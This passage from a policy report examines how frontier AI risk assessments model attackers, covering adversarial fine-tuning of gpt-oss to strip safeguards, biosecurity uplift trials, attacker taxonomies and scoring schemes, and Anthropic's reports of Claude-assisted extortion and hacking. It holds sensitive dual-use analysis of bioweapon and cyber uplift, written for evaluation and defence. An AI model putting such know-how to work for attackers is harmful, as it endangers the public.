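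Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of professional-level hacking puzzles. They consider that many attempts feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching published code for flaws, but a deterrent to one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network.

OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing gpt-oss. First, the altered model was generally no more capable than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Second, other open models were nearly as capable, so the release would add little. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing what the best models could do. They say the results contributed to the decision but were not a complete assessment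 of the risk.

The comparison with open models is stronger than it looks in one way, because the researchers did not retrain the competitors. An attacker could have done so, which would have narrowed gpt-oss's lead. But the lead was clearest in troubleshooting unpublished protocols, which is close to the practical help that novices most lack, so a small average difference could understate gpt-oss's advantage in the skill that matters.

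The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring than it was in 2025. It was reassuring then because o3 itself was below the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, not because o3 was closed or more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, rates the company's Astra model "Critical", the first of its models to reach that threshold. A developer could now publish an open model that is well behind the best closed one but still dangerous in attackers' hands.

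### From the strongest attacker to the weaker ones

Wallace and colleagues also expected their results to help estimate an upper bound on what novices could gain, because building some of the training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. This reasoning is sound as far as the model's own abilities go. If a well-funded team with excellent tools cannot get a correct answer out of a model, an amateur probably cannot either.

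An evaluator who tests a model alone can start with the strongest attacker, but one who measures uplift in people needs participants from several tiers. Suppose a model raises an expert's chance of success from 70 to 75 per cent and a novice's from 5 to 20. A trial with only experts would find a gain of 5 percentage points and miss the novices' gain of 15.

The attacker most skilled at altering models may be weak in biology. In the gpt-oss tests, the model answered without a biologist to guide it. An experienced microbiologist could break a problem into better questions and discard obviously wrong answers, and so might get more out of an altered copy than the people who altered it. The tests therefore give a good estimate of the upper limit, but they don't guarantee it.

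Later methods can raise the limit too. OpenAI now treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. Wallace and colleagues list several ways attackers might get better results than they did, including larger training sets, better tools and the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

These differences between tiers shrink when a model works alone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing evidence that leading models can plan and conduct attacks in pursuit of broader goals, especially when their safeguards are lowered. OpenAI defines its top cyber tier by what a model can do without human intervention, so the definition doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. If a model can find a flaw, write the attack and carry it out after one instruction, an amateur may do nearly as much damage with it as an expert. A test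 of the model alone then comes close to measuring what attackers in every tier could do with it, provided they can all run it.

### What open-weight developers have published

Developers that publish weights have the most reason to name the attackers they are worried about. Yet Zhang found that closed developers wrote most of the descriptions of attackers, and that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not disclosed any. The twelve developers in his survey do not include Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Chinese developer of the Kimi models) or the French developer Mistral.

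Z.ai is a partial exception in 2026, since it helped write the framework that defines four types of user, from ordinary users to well-resourced actors. The types specify how much evaluators should alter a model before testing it, but not whether they should recruit a biologist.

Meta, whose policy names attackers, now publishes open weights again. It released Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence on 10 August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives its size as 30 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit easily on a single large chip. Far more people can therefore run and retrain it than can do so with GLM-5.3. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

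Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model in the Muse family. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes tests of Spark, a closed model in that family, in the same three areas and under the framework that grades attackers by skill and resources. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, so those tests offer some reassurance about Glimmer. But people can retrain Glimmer on their own machines, which they cannot do with Spark. To find out how much that matters, evaluators would have to give Glimmer to an attacker with the skill and money to alter it, like the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

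SiliconANGLE reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that more open models will follow and that Meta's board is adopting a structure for setting safety criteria. The board could make the criteria much easier to check by stating how much skill, time and money its "well-resourced group" has.

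## Lone actors, groups and states in biosecurity risk assessment

Developers' policies describe people who might misuse a model in terms of their education, skill or money. Biosecurity analysts, who work on stopping people from deliberately making, stealing or releasing harmful microbes, usually begin by asking whether the attacker is one person, a group or a state. They treat insiders, who have authorised access to a laboratory or its materials, separately because an insider may act alone or work for a group or a state.

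### What each kind of attacker has and lacks

A lone actor does all the work alone. The boundary between a lone actor and a group is loose. Zhang, for example, puts up to four people who share every task in the same grade as one person. A group is an organisation outside government, such as a cult or a terrorist network, while a state programme has a government's money and legal protection. The table lists the typical features of each, and real attackers may differ.

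| Attacker | Knowledge | Laboratory access | People and time | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Whatever one person knows | Usually none, except through a job or a course | One person, perhaps with years to spend | No accomplice can inform on them, but they have nobody to ask for help |
| Group | Varies, but members can combine different skills | May rent or build a laboratory | Several people who can divide the work | Any member or supplier may give it away |
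| State programme | Can train or hire specialists | Its own laboratories | Large staff and many years | Can hide behind lawful research, but foreign intelligence services look for it |
| Insider | Usually knows the site and its materials | Already authorised | Depends on whether they have backing | Their presence looks normal |

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect AI to help lone actors, groups and insiders in different ways. A lone actor mainly gains information and troubleshooting advice, but still has to do the laboratory work. A group can make more of the same information because it can pool skills and equipment. Insiders can get around identity checks and monitoring, so a model's safeguards do less to stop them. They also already have access to a laboratory, which no chatbot can provide. If an insider lacks only one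 piece of knowledge, a little advice may be enough.

Secrecy can also make an attacker less competent. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that hinder learning. A group that keeps its members apart so that none can betray the rest also stops them from learning from each other.

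### Why every stage has to succeed

A biological attack requires a series of steps, which analysts call the risk chain, and failure at any one of them ends the attempt. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent.

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that all earlier stages succeeded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out this calculation for cyberattacks, and the same reasoning applies in biology. The next table uses four stages and invented figures for a lone novice.

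| Case | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Delivery | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 30% | 1% | 20% | 0.012% |
| Model helps with planning only | 80% | 30% | 1% | 20% | 0.048% |
| Model doubles the chance at every stage | 40% | 60% | 2% | 40% | 0.192% |

A model that makes the novice four times as likely to succeed at planning also makes the whole attack four times as likely to succeed. But the chance of success rises only from about 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 2,100, because the novice will almost certainly fail in the laboratory. Even if the other three stages were certain to succeed, the attack would have at most a 1 per cent chance of success.

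Modest help at every stage has a larger effect, because the gains multiply. Doubling all four chances makes the attack 16 times as likely, or about 1 in 520. Qureshi and colleagues describe a dispute over this point. Sandberg and Nelson calculated in 2020 that easing several steps raises the chance of success, assuming a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that a biological AI tool adds real risk only if it can affect the whole chain by itself. The arithmetic supports Sandberg and Nelson, though the chance of success may still be small after a sixteenfold increase.

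Averaging over different kinds of attacker can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose one attacker in ten has a 50 per cent chance at each of the four stages, and the other nine have no chance at any of them. The average chance at each stage is 5 per cent, and multiplying the four averages gives 1 in 160,000. The correct figure for an attacker chosen at random is 1 in 160, because an attacker who passes one stage is more likely to pass the others. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own model does not adjust the chances for an attacker's tier or account for correlation between stages. They also conclude that the evidence in biology is too limited to support a numerical threshold for dangerous models.

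### How much practical skill an attack needs

The invented figure of 1 per cent for laboratory work reflects a common view that practical skill is the main obstacle for novices. According to George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley thinks policy experts underestimate this obstacle because they reason from nuclear weapons, where the hard part is getting scarce material rather than, as with biological weapons, getting the knowledge.

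Much of that knowledge is tacit, and researchers distinguish three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across the members of a team that has worked together. A model can supply some of the weak kind, and a lone actor can acquire the somatic kind through practice but cannot hold all of the communal kind.

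Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet factory that had detailed instructions for a weapon but could not make it until the designers came to work alongside the staff. She argues that instructions also need adapting to local equipment and conditions, and that an untrained user cannot tell whether an AI model's advice is right.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, take the opposite view. They write for SecureBio, the non-profit that helped test gpt-oss for biological risk, and they object to treating every practical skill as one barrier. They estimate how long a beginner would need to learn each kind:

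| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

By these estimates, a patient lone actor could learn the basic skills within months, and Jia and colleagues say the simplest route to misuse requires only those skills. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera stresses how hard even basic work can be, noting that students sometimes need more than 50 tries to measure a liquid correctly. The two accounts are compatible, since a student could make 50 tries in a few days.

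Much of the disagreement is about which stages of an attack to count. Jia and colleagues discuss producing a harmful microbe. Ouagrham-Gormley also includes the stages needed to turn it into a weapon, such as making it in quantity, keeping it stable and spreading it, each of which requires different skills. An analyst who worries about a crude attack on a few people should therefore assume a lower barrier than one who worries about a weapon that could kill thousands.

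### Novices, sub-experts and experts

Ouagrham-Gormley also sorts people by what they know. As Zhang summarises her 2014 typology, a novice has a general education but no specific or practical expertise. A sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge and expertise in a relevant discipline but has never developed a weapon. An expert has both theoretical knowledge and practical experience.

This definition of an expert is demanding enough that a professor who has worked with viruses for 20 years is a sub-expert. According to George Mason University's account, even a thorough understanding of civilian uses does not easily become expertise in weapons. The "expert virologists" with whom AI developers compare their models are people Ouagrham-Gormley would call sub-experts.

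The typology cuts across the division into lone actors, groups and states, as these hypothetical examples show:

| Attacker | Novice | Sub-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | A student with a grievance | A university microbiologist | A retired weapons scientist |
| Group | A cult with no trained scientists | A network that has recruited biologists | A network that has hired former weapons staff |
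| State programme | A new programme staffed from unrelated fields | A new programme staffed by civilian researchers | A long-established programme |

A group does not always rank above a lone actor. Ten novices in a cult can divide the work and keep going when one gives up, but they may all miss a mistake that a lone microbiologist would see at once. An analyst who assumes that a group is more capable than an individual will overrate the cult and underrate the microbiologist.

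In 2024 Rose, Moulange, Smith and Nelson published a finer scheme for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Zhang, it separates individuals from groups and grades each on their skill in biological research, AI research, training large models and customising existing ones. It therefore covers skill in biology, whereas Tse and colleagues' user types cover only what people can do with a model. Because all four grades measure skills, a planner would still need to consider materials, laboratory access and time.

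### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most trials of uplift have tested novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one in a laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

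From June to August 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together simulated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with unlimited attempts. Their only training was in safety and, before the trial, in how to use AI models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's.

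The trial was uninformative on this point because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They calculate that, at the low rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The group with models did better on other measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 69 per cent of the group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the first into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

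Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis. They estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28 per cent would succeed with a model, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance. It suggests that the models of that time gave a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

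More than half the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which supports Jia and colleagues' view of basic skills. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. But the low success rate on all three core tasks shows that people who can learn one skill in a few weeks may still fail at a longer piece of work.

### Written and computer-based tasks

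Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. The study came from the company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities. A different Zhang, who wrote the attacker taxonomy, cites this trial for a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy.

The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and programming experience, did the longer tasks, each either with models or without.

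The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Novices with models still got most of the problems wrong, but they beat specialists on three of the four sets that had specialists' scores. The specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the study doesn't show how novices compare with specialists who also use models.

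Models made no clear difference on one set of tasks. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper for those tasks, and they suspect this removed the models' advantage. If so, the models helped partly by finding the right information, which is most useful to an attacker who has no other way to find it.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different stages of the chain. A written task ends with a correct answer, but a laboratory participant had to recognise a good answer, act on it, notice when something had gone wrong and then succeed at the next task. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. A safety assessment that multiplies a novice's chance of completing an attack by four, based on the written study, assumes that the laboratory stages improve enough to make up the rest.

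Both studies used models from 2025 and tested people working alone, so they provide little evidence about groups, trained biologists or later models. They also leave out getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. But in other respects their results may understate what a determined attacker could do. The 39 laboratory sessions totalled 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and participants could not study at home. A lone actor who spent two years on a project would have far more practice.

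### Bad advice and newer models

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that poor hands-on skill was only part of the problem in the laboratory trial. It examines participants' notebooks and their conversations with models, focusing on one core task that began with a purely computational step, choosing the right materials from a list.

Sixty people in the group with models had reached that step, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could work in their final attempt. Twelve of the 60 completed the task, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29, so the practical work was probably less of an obstacle than it had seemed. The 29 may also have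 been more capable than the others, who would then have done worse at the practical work even with correct advice.

Many of the novices' wrong choices followed wrong advice from the models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told a reporter that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect new trials to show more uplift. Better advice would remove one cause of failure, but only another laboratory trial can show how many novices would still fail because they lack skill.

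Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for producing one dangerous virus, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or the open model Kimi K3. Assessors checked the plans against 14 requirements. This design measures marginal risk more directly than a comparison with internet search. But the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, covered only one virus and involved no laboratory work. Reflection says that laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

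Automation could also reduce the skill that users need. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system, or how much it would help them. For now, insiders, states and well-funded groups are the most likely to have access to one.

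### Evidence on groups and trained biologists

Groups and specialists have received much less attention. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial in which 15 teams planned attacks with or without a model. The model made no significant difference to their plans. The paper also lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift. Both trials used models that are long out of date.

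Newer models seem to help specialists more. The press article *Bio hazards* reports Anthropic's finding that its Opus and Mythos models help biologists with doctorates work much faster and write better plans for complex experiments. A better plan does not guarantee a successful experiment, but these biologists have the laboratory skill to test it. In the risk chain, the model improves planning for people whose chance of succeeding in the laboratory is already well above zero.

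Richard Moulange, who helped write the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's scheme, told Robert Wiblin that the field has concentrated too much on novices and that mid-tier actors pose the real danger. *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, a summary of the interview, says that most tests use novices partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful. The number of trials on novices is therefore a poor measure of their share of the danger.

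### Relative and absolute gains

Even perfect trials would not settle which gains matter most. Chan and colleagues suggest that states and similarly equipped groups may improve proportionally less because they are already capable. But a small improvement could have a greater absolute effect if the attacker also has specialists, private data and advanced laboratories.

An invented example of a state programme shows how far the two measures can diverge. Without a model, the programme has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at planning, 95 per cent at materials, 80 per cent at laboratory work and 80 per cent at delivery, so its overall chance of success is 57.8 per cent. If a model raises only the figure for laboratory work, from 80 to 84 per cent, the overall chance rises to 60.6 per cent.

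| Attacker | Without the model | With the model | Relative gain | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice (help with planning only) | 0.012% | 0.048% | 300% | 0.036 percentage points |
| State programme | 57.8% | 60.6% | 5% | 2.9 percentage points |

The novice's relative gain is 60 times the state's, but the state's absolute gain is about 80 times the novice's. If a successful attack by either caused the same harm, the model would add about as much expected harm to one attempt by the state as to 80 attempts by novices. A state's attack would probably do more damage, which would raise that number, but states may be much less willing to attack. The comparison therefore depends on how many attackers of each kind would try.

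Anthropic's separate thresholds for people with basic training and for expert-backed teams reflect concern about both relative and absolute gains in an attacker's chance of success. A developer that considered only relative gain would concentrate on novices and could miss a dangerous improvement in a capable programme. If it considered only absolute gain per attempt, it could ignore thousands of people who each have a tiny chance of success.

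Who benefits also depends on the type of AI tool. Sandbrink (2023) distinguished language models, which could help non-experts with laboratory work, from biological design tools, specialised models for tasks such as designing proteins. Qureshi and colleagues judged that one such tool, ESM3, could make four of the seven steps in the risk chain easier for people with enough biological expertise. Its smallest version has only 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, so hardware is hardly an obstacle. A trial that gave the tool to untrained students would probably find little uplift, because it would leave out the experts the tool helps most.

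A state's absolute gain may matter less to a decision about publishing weights than the table suggests, because a leading state may be able to steal a closed model or build its own. A group of trained biologists without a state's resources probably could not do either. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university training in biology to benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Such people may also have the laboratory skill to use what they learn, so an open release could give them capabilities they lacked.

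## One scale or several grades

A group of trained biologists may have more scientific skill than a ransomware gang but much less money. A single scale has to rank one above the other, even though it isn't obvious which should be higher. This causes little trouble if skill, money, staff and time rise together, as they do in RAND's definitions apart from the insiders in OC3. But real attackers can be strong in one respect and weak in another, so some pairs have no natural order.

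### Partly ordered attackers

When planners grade attackers separately on several attributes, one attacker outranks another if its grades are at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. If each has a higher grade than the other on some attribute, the grades alone do not rank them. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order because it can leave some pairs unranked.

When attackers are graded on many attributes, most pairs may have no clear order. For example, a scheme might have five attributes with five grades each and a sixth with four. If two attackers are picked at random from all the possible combinations of grades, the first has a 60 per cent chance of equalling or beating the second on each five-grade attribute, and a 62.5 per cent chance on the four-grade one. Its chance of doing so on all six is 0.6⁵ × 0.625, or about 4.9 per cent. The second attacker has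 the same chance of equalling or beating the first on all six, so only about one pair in ten has a clear order.

That calculation assumes the six grades are unrelated. If they always rose together, any two attackers would either rank clearly or tie exactly. Real attackers' grades are probably partly related, because money buys both staff and equipment. A single scale is therefore safer for comparing criminal hacking groups with one another than for comparing a hacking group with a lone biologist.

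### Zhang's six attributes

The numbers in that calculation come from Zhang's taxonomy, which gives each attacker six separate grades, together called its attribute profile.

| Attribute | What it grades | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill at using and altering AI models | Writes prompts in existing services | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
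| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the field of the attack | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | Number of people and how they work together | One person, or up to four who share every task | 100 or more people, with records that outlast individual members |
| Operational infrastructure (four grades) | Equipment and access the attacker already has | What anyone can buy or download | Large permanent facilities |
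| Financial capacity | Money to buy more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Length of the whole effort, including preparation | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang adapted most of the grades from existing theories. The organisational grades, for example, draw on a model of terrorist groups that its author had applied to 254 cases. For the money and time grades, Zhang instead looked for natural divisions in data about past attacks.

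Zhang's main source on money is a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Nearly all fall in the two lowest grades, which together cover budgets up to $50,000. The higher grades rest on a few well-known cases. In 2026 dollars, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000, which puts them in the third grade, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million, which puts it in the fifth. Zhang calls the top grade preliminary because expensive attacks are rare and their finances are hard to reconstruct. The data also record only what attackers spent, while the grade is supposed to measure what they could spend. A group that carried out a $10,000 plot may have had much more money available.

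One of the two sources for the time grades is a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, of which 272 had usable dates. About 5 per cent of those plots took less than a day to plan, and 98 per cent ended within three years. Zhang says the middle half took between 20 and 95 days, but the quartiles he lists give a median of about 95 days and a middle half between 20 and 285. By those quartiles, at least a quarter of the plots belong in the top grade, which includes both seven months of planning and three years.

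For cyberattacks, Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders were inside a network before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 12 per cent of intrusions lasted more than six months. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism data cover preparation while Mandiant's cover the attack itself, and he treats both as rough proxies. Mandiant's figures also depend on how quickly defenders catch intruders, since an intruder caught after a week may have planned to stay for a year.

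### Two profiles and their sums

Zhang works through two examples. The first is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and has pursued the same aim for months. The second is a group of five criminals who want money quickly. They have better tools and more money, but know little about their targets.

| Attribute | Radicalised researcher | Small criminal group |
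|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 2 | 3 |
| Prior domain knowledge | 3 | 2 |
| Organisational capacity | 1 | 2 |
| Operational infrastructure | 2 | 3 |
| Financial capacity | 1 | 3 |
| Time horizon | 4 | 2 |
| **Plain sum** | **13** | **15** |
| **Sum with knowledge and time counted twice** | **20** | **19** |

The researcher has the higher grade on two attributes and the group on four, so neither outranks the other. Zhang does not add up the grades. Doing so would be a mistake, because the ranking would depend as much on the analyst's choice of weights as on the attackers. The group has the higher total if all attributes count equally, but the researcher does if knowledge and time count double. An analyst might reasonably use equal weights for a quick computer intrusion and double those two for a slow biological project.

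The researcher's knowledge grade of 3 is for biology and the group's 2 is for hacking, so any overall ranking should at least be limited to one kind of attack.

Zhang argues that calling both the researcher and the criminals "moderately capable" would hide what each needs from a model. The researcher mainly needs help with planning, while the criminals need information about their targets and about methods they have not used before.

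The examples also show how easy it is to assign the wrong grade. Zhang describes the researcher as having minimal experience with AI beyond consumer services, which fits grade 1, but assigns grade 2, which is for people who run their own models. He describes the group's skill with AI as "intermediate", his label for grade 2, but assigns grade 3. Lowering both grades by one would not change their order under either weighting, but lowering only the researcher's would make the weighted comparison a tie.

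### A points system in official use

Despite these problems, some official schemes add up an attacker's attributes. Companies that want a certificate for a secure product, such as a smartcard, often use the Common Criteria, an international standard. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out five categories of "attack potential", from Basic to Beyond High. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) explains that the rating depends on five factors: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, the opportunity to attack it, and equipment. Developers use attack potential to describe the attackers they expect, and evaluators to describe those a product can resist.

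The rating helps determine whether a product is certified. According to FMV, the Swedish defence agency that certifies products under the scheme, one of the standard's assurance levels requires products to resist attackers with Basic potential. A flaw that only an attacker with Moderate potential could exploit does not count against a product at that level. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) applies the method to hardware under the European Union's certification scheme.

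Adding points assumes that one factor can make up for another. In a hypothetical scheme, one attack might score 6 points for needing an expert and 1 for taking a week, while another scores 2 for needing a competent amateur and 5 for taking two months. Both total 7, which is reasonable if an amateur can replace expertise with two months of trial and error. But adding points doesn't work when the missing factor is indispensable. For example, a biologist with unlimited time still cannot grow a microbe without some kind of laboratory.

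The Common Criteria avoid part of this problem by scoring one attack on one product, so the evaluators know which factors matter. The points given to each factor, such as the attacker's expertise, are still a judgement, but everyone uses the same ones, so two laboratories that test similar smartcards can compare their results.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) separates finding an attack from carrying it out. An expert may need months to find an attack, but once someone publishes a script for it, others can repeat it with much less effort. The official score adds the points for both phases, so it describes the first attacker better than the ones who follow. An AI model that finds the attack for its user can have a similar effect to a published script.

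*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Anthropic, also uses addition, in a score that ranks misuse of the company's Claude models from 0 to 100. It adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Multiplication would give a score of zero to somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim yet, and Anthropic wants to notice that person early. The drawback is that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so a score like this is unsuited to forecasting the harm from a release.

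### The case for one scale

Zhang's grades allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 profiles. Testing one model against all of them would cost $1.25 billion at an assumed $100,000 per test. A law could not list a separate rule for each profile, and a company's board would struggle to discuss more than a handful. A rough shared scale may therefore lead to better decisions than a precise description that takes too long to use. RAND chose a single scale knowing that it simplified the attackers.

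Separate grades also give analysts more to disagree about. If two analysts have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each of six attributes, independently of the others, they have only a 26 per cent chance of agreeing on the whole profile (0.8⁶). But they can see which attributes they disagree about, whereas two analysts who put the same attacker in OC2 and OC3 may not know whether they disagree about skill, staff or money.

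Evaluators do not need to test every profile. Many are implausible, such as an organisation of 100 people with large permanent facilities and less than $1,000. The partial order also lets one test cover many profiles. If an attacker with grade 3 on every attribute fails at a task even with the model's help, attackers with no grade above 3 should fail too, which covers 3⁶, or 729, profiles. A failure by an attacker with grade 4 on every attribute would cover 4,096, about a third of the total. If the attacker succeeds, however, evaluators have to test weaker ones to find out which of them would also succeed.

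Planners can also group attacker profiles and then rank the groups. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, uses this approach on a much larger scale. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that its designers sorted about 15 million combinations of attributes into 270 sets, asked experts to compare examples from the sets, and used the answers to rank the sets by severity. Experts could rank groups of attackers the same way, but they would need a separate ranking for each kind of attack and would have far fewer real cases to learn from than experts on software flaws do.

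Nobody has yet shown that Zhang's grades predict anything. He wrote the taxonomy as his master's final project at Tsinghua University in June 2026, checked it himself against 13 published conditions for a useful taxonomy, and judged that it met them all. He did not test whether different people would give the same attacker the same grades, or whether attackers with higher grades succeed more often. The taxonomy is therefore best used as a checklist of what to specify before a test.

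A sensible compromise is to grade the attributes separately during the analysis and combine the grades only when a decision is needed. The decision-makers can then see how much each attribute counted toward the result and try other weightings. If a model looks safe to publish under one reasonable weighting and dangerous under another, they should know that before they vote.

### A model can change its user's grade

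All of these schemes grade the attacker before the attack. An AI model can then supply some of the skill and labour that the grades measure. If a model does the work of nine colleagues for an OC2 hacker, that hacker may be able to carry out an operation that used to require an OC3 team, without a larger budget or more people.

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of this. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one criminal who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in about a month. The model searched for vulnerable systems, helped break into networks, analysed the stolen files and wrote ransom notes. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000. Anthropic concluded that a single operator can now have the impact of a criminal team.

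But this operator was not a novice. In a shorter account of the case, Anthropic (2025) calls the operator a sophisticated cybercriminal. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, who said that one sophisticated person could now do what used to take a team of sophisticated people. In Zhang's terms, the model raised the operator's effective grade for organisation, but the case shows much less about whether the model can replace knowledge.

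The number of victims is also weak evidence of a higher tier. The operator chose targets partly by scanning the internet for vulnerable systems, an opportunistic approach that RAND places at OC2 or below. Breaking into 17 poorly defended organisations takes a lot of work, but it doesn't require the ability to break into a well-defended one.

Two other cases in the 2025 report are better evidence that a model can replace skill. A seller in Britain offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but apparently could not write the encryption without Claude. North Korean workers held programming jobs at Western companies although they seemed unable to write basic code or professional emails themselves. Anthropic inferred these limits from what the seller and the workers asked the model. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since skilled people also delegate easy tasks. The workers' employers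 were apparently satisfied with the results, but the report gives no evidence that the seller's customers carried out successful attacks.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made the broader claim that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its main examples is a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14, using several AI agents at once. Another example is a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations and had AI agents search security products around the clock for unknown flaws. In one month, the agents found more than a dozen possible flaws.

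The two members of the second group whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates were studying at a school of computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. CyberScoop's description of the group as "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates" leaves out this experience and makes its members sound like beginners. The lone activist built a custom scanning tool and exploited a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software. Claude helped develop that attack, so the report doesn't show how much of the skill was the activist's own.

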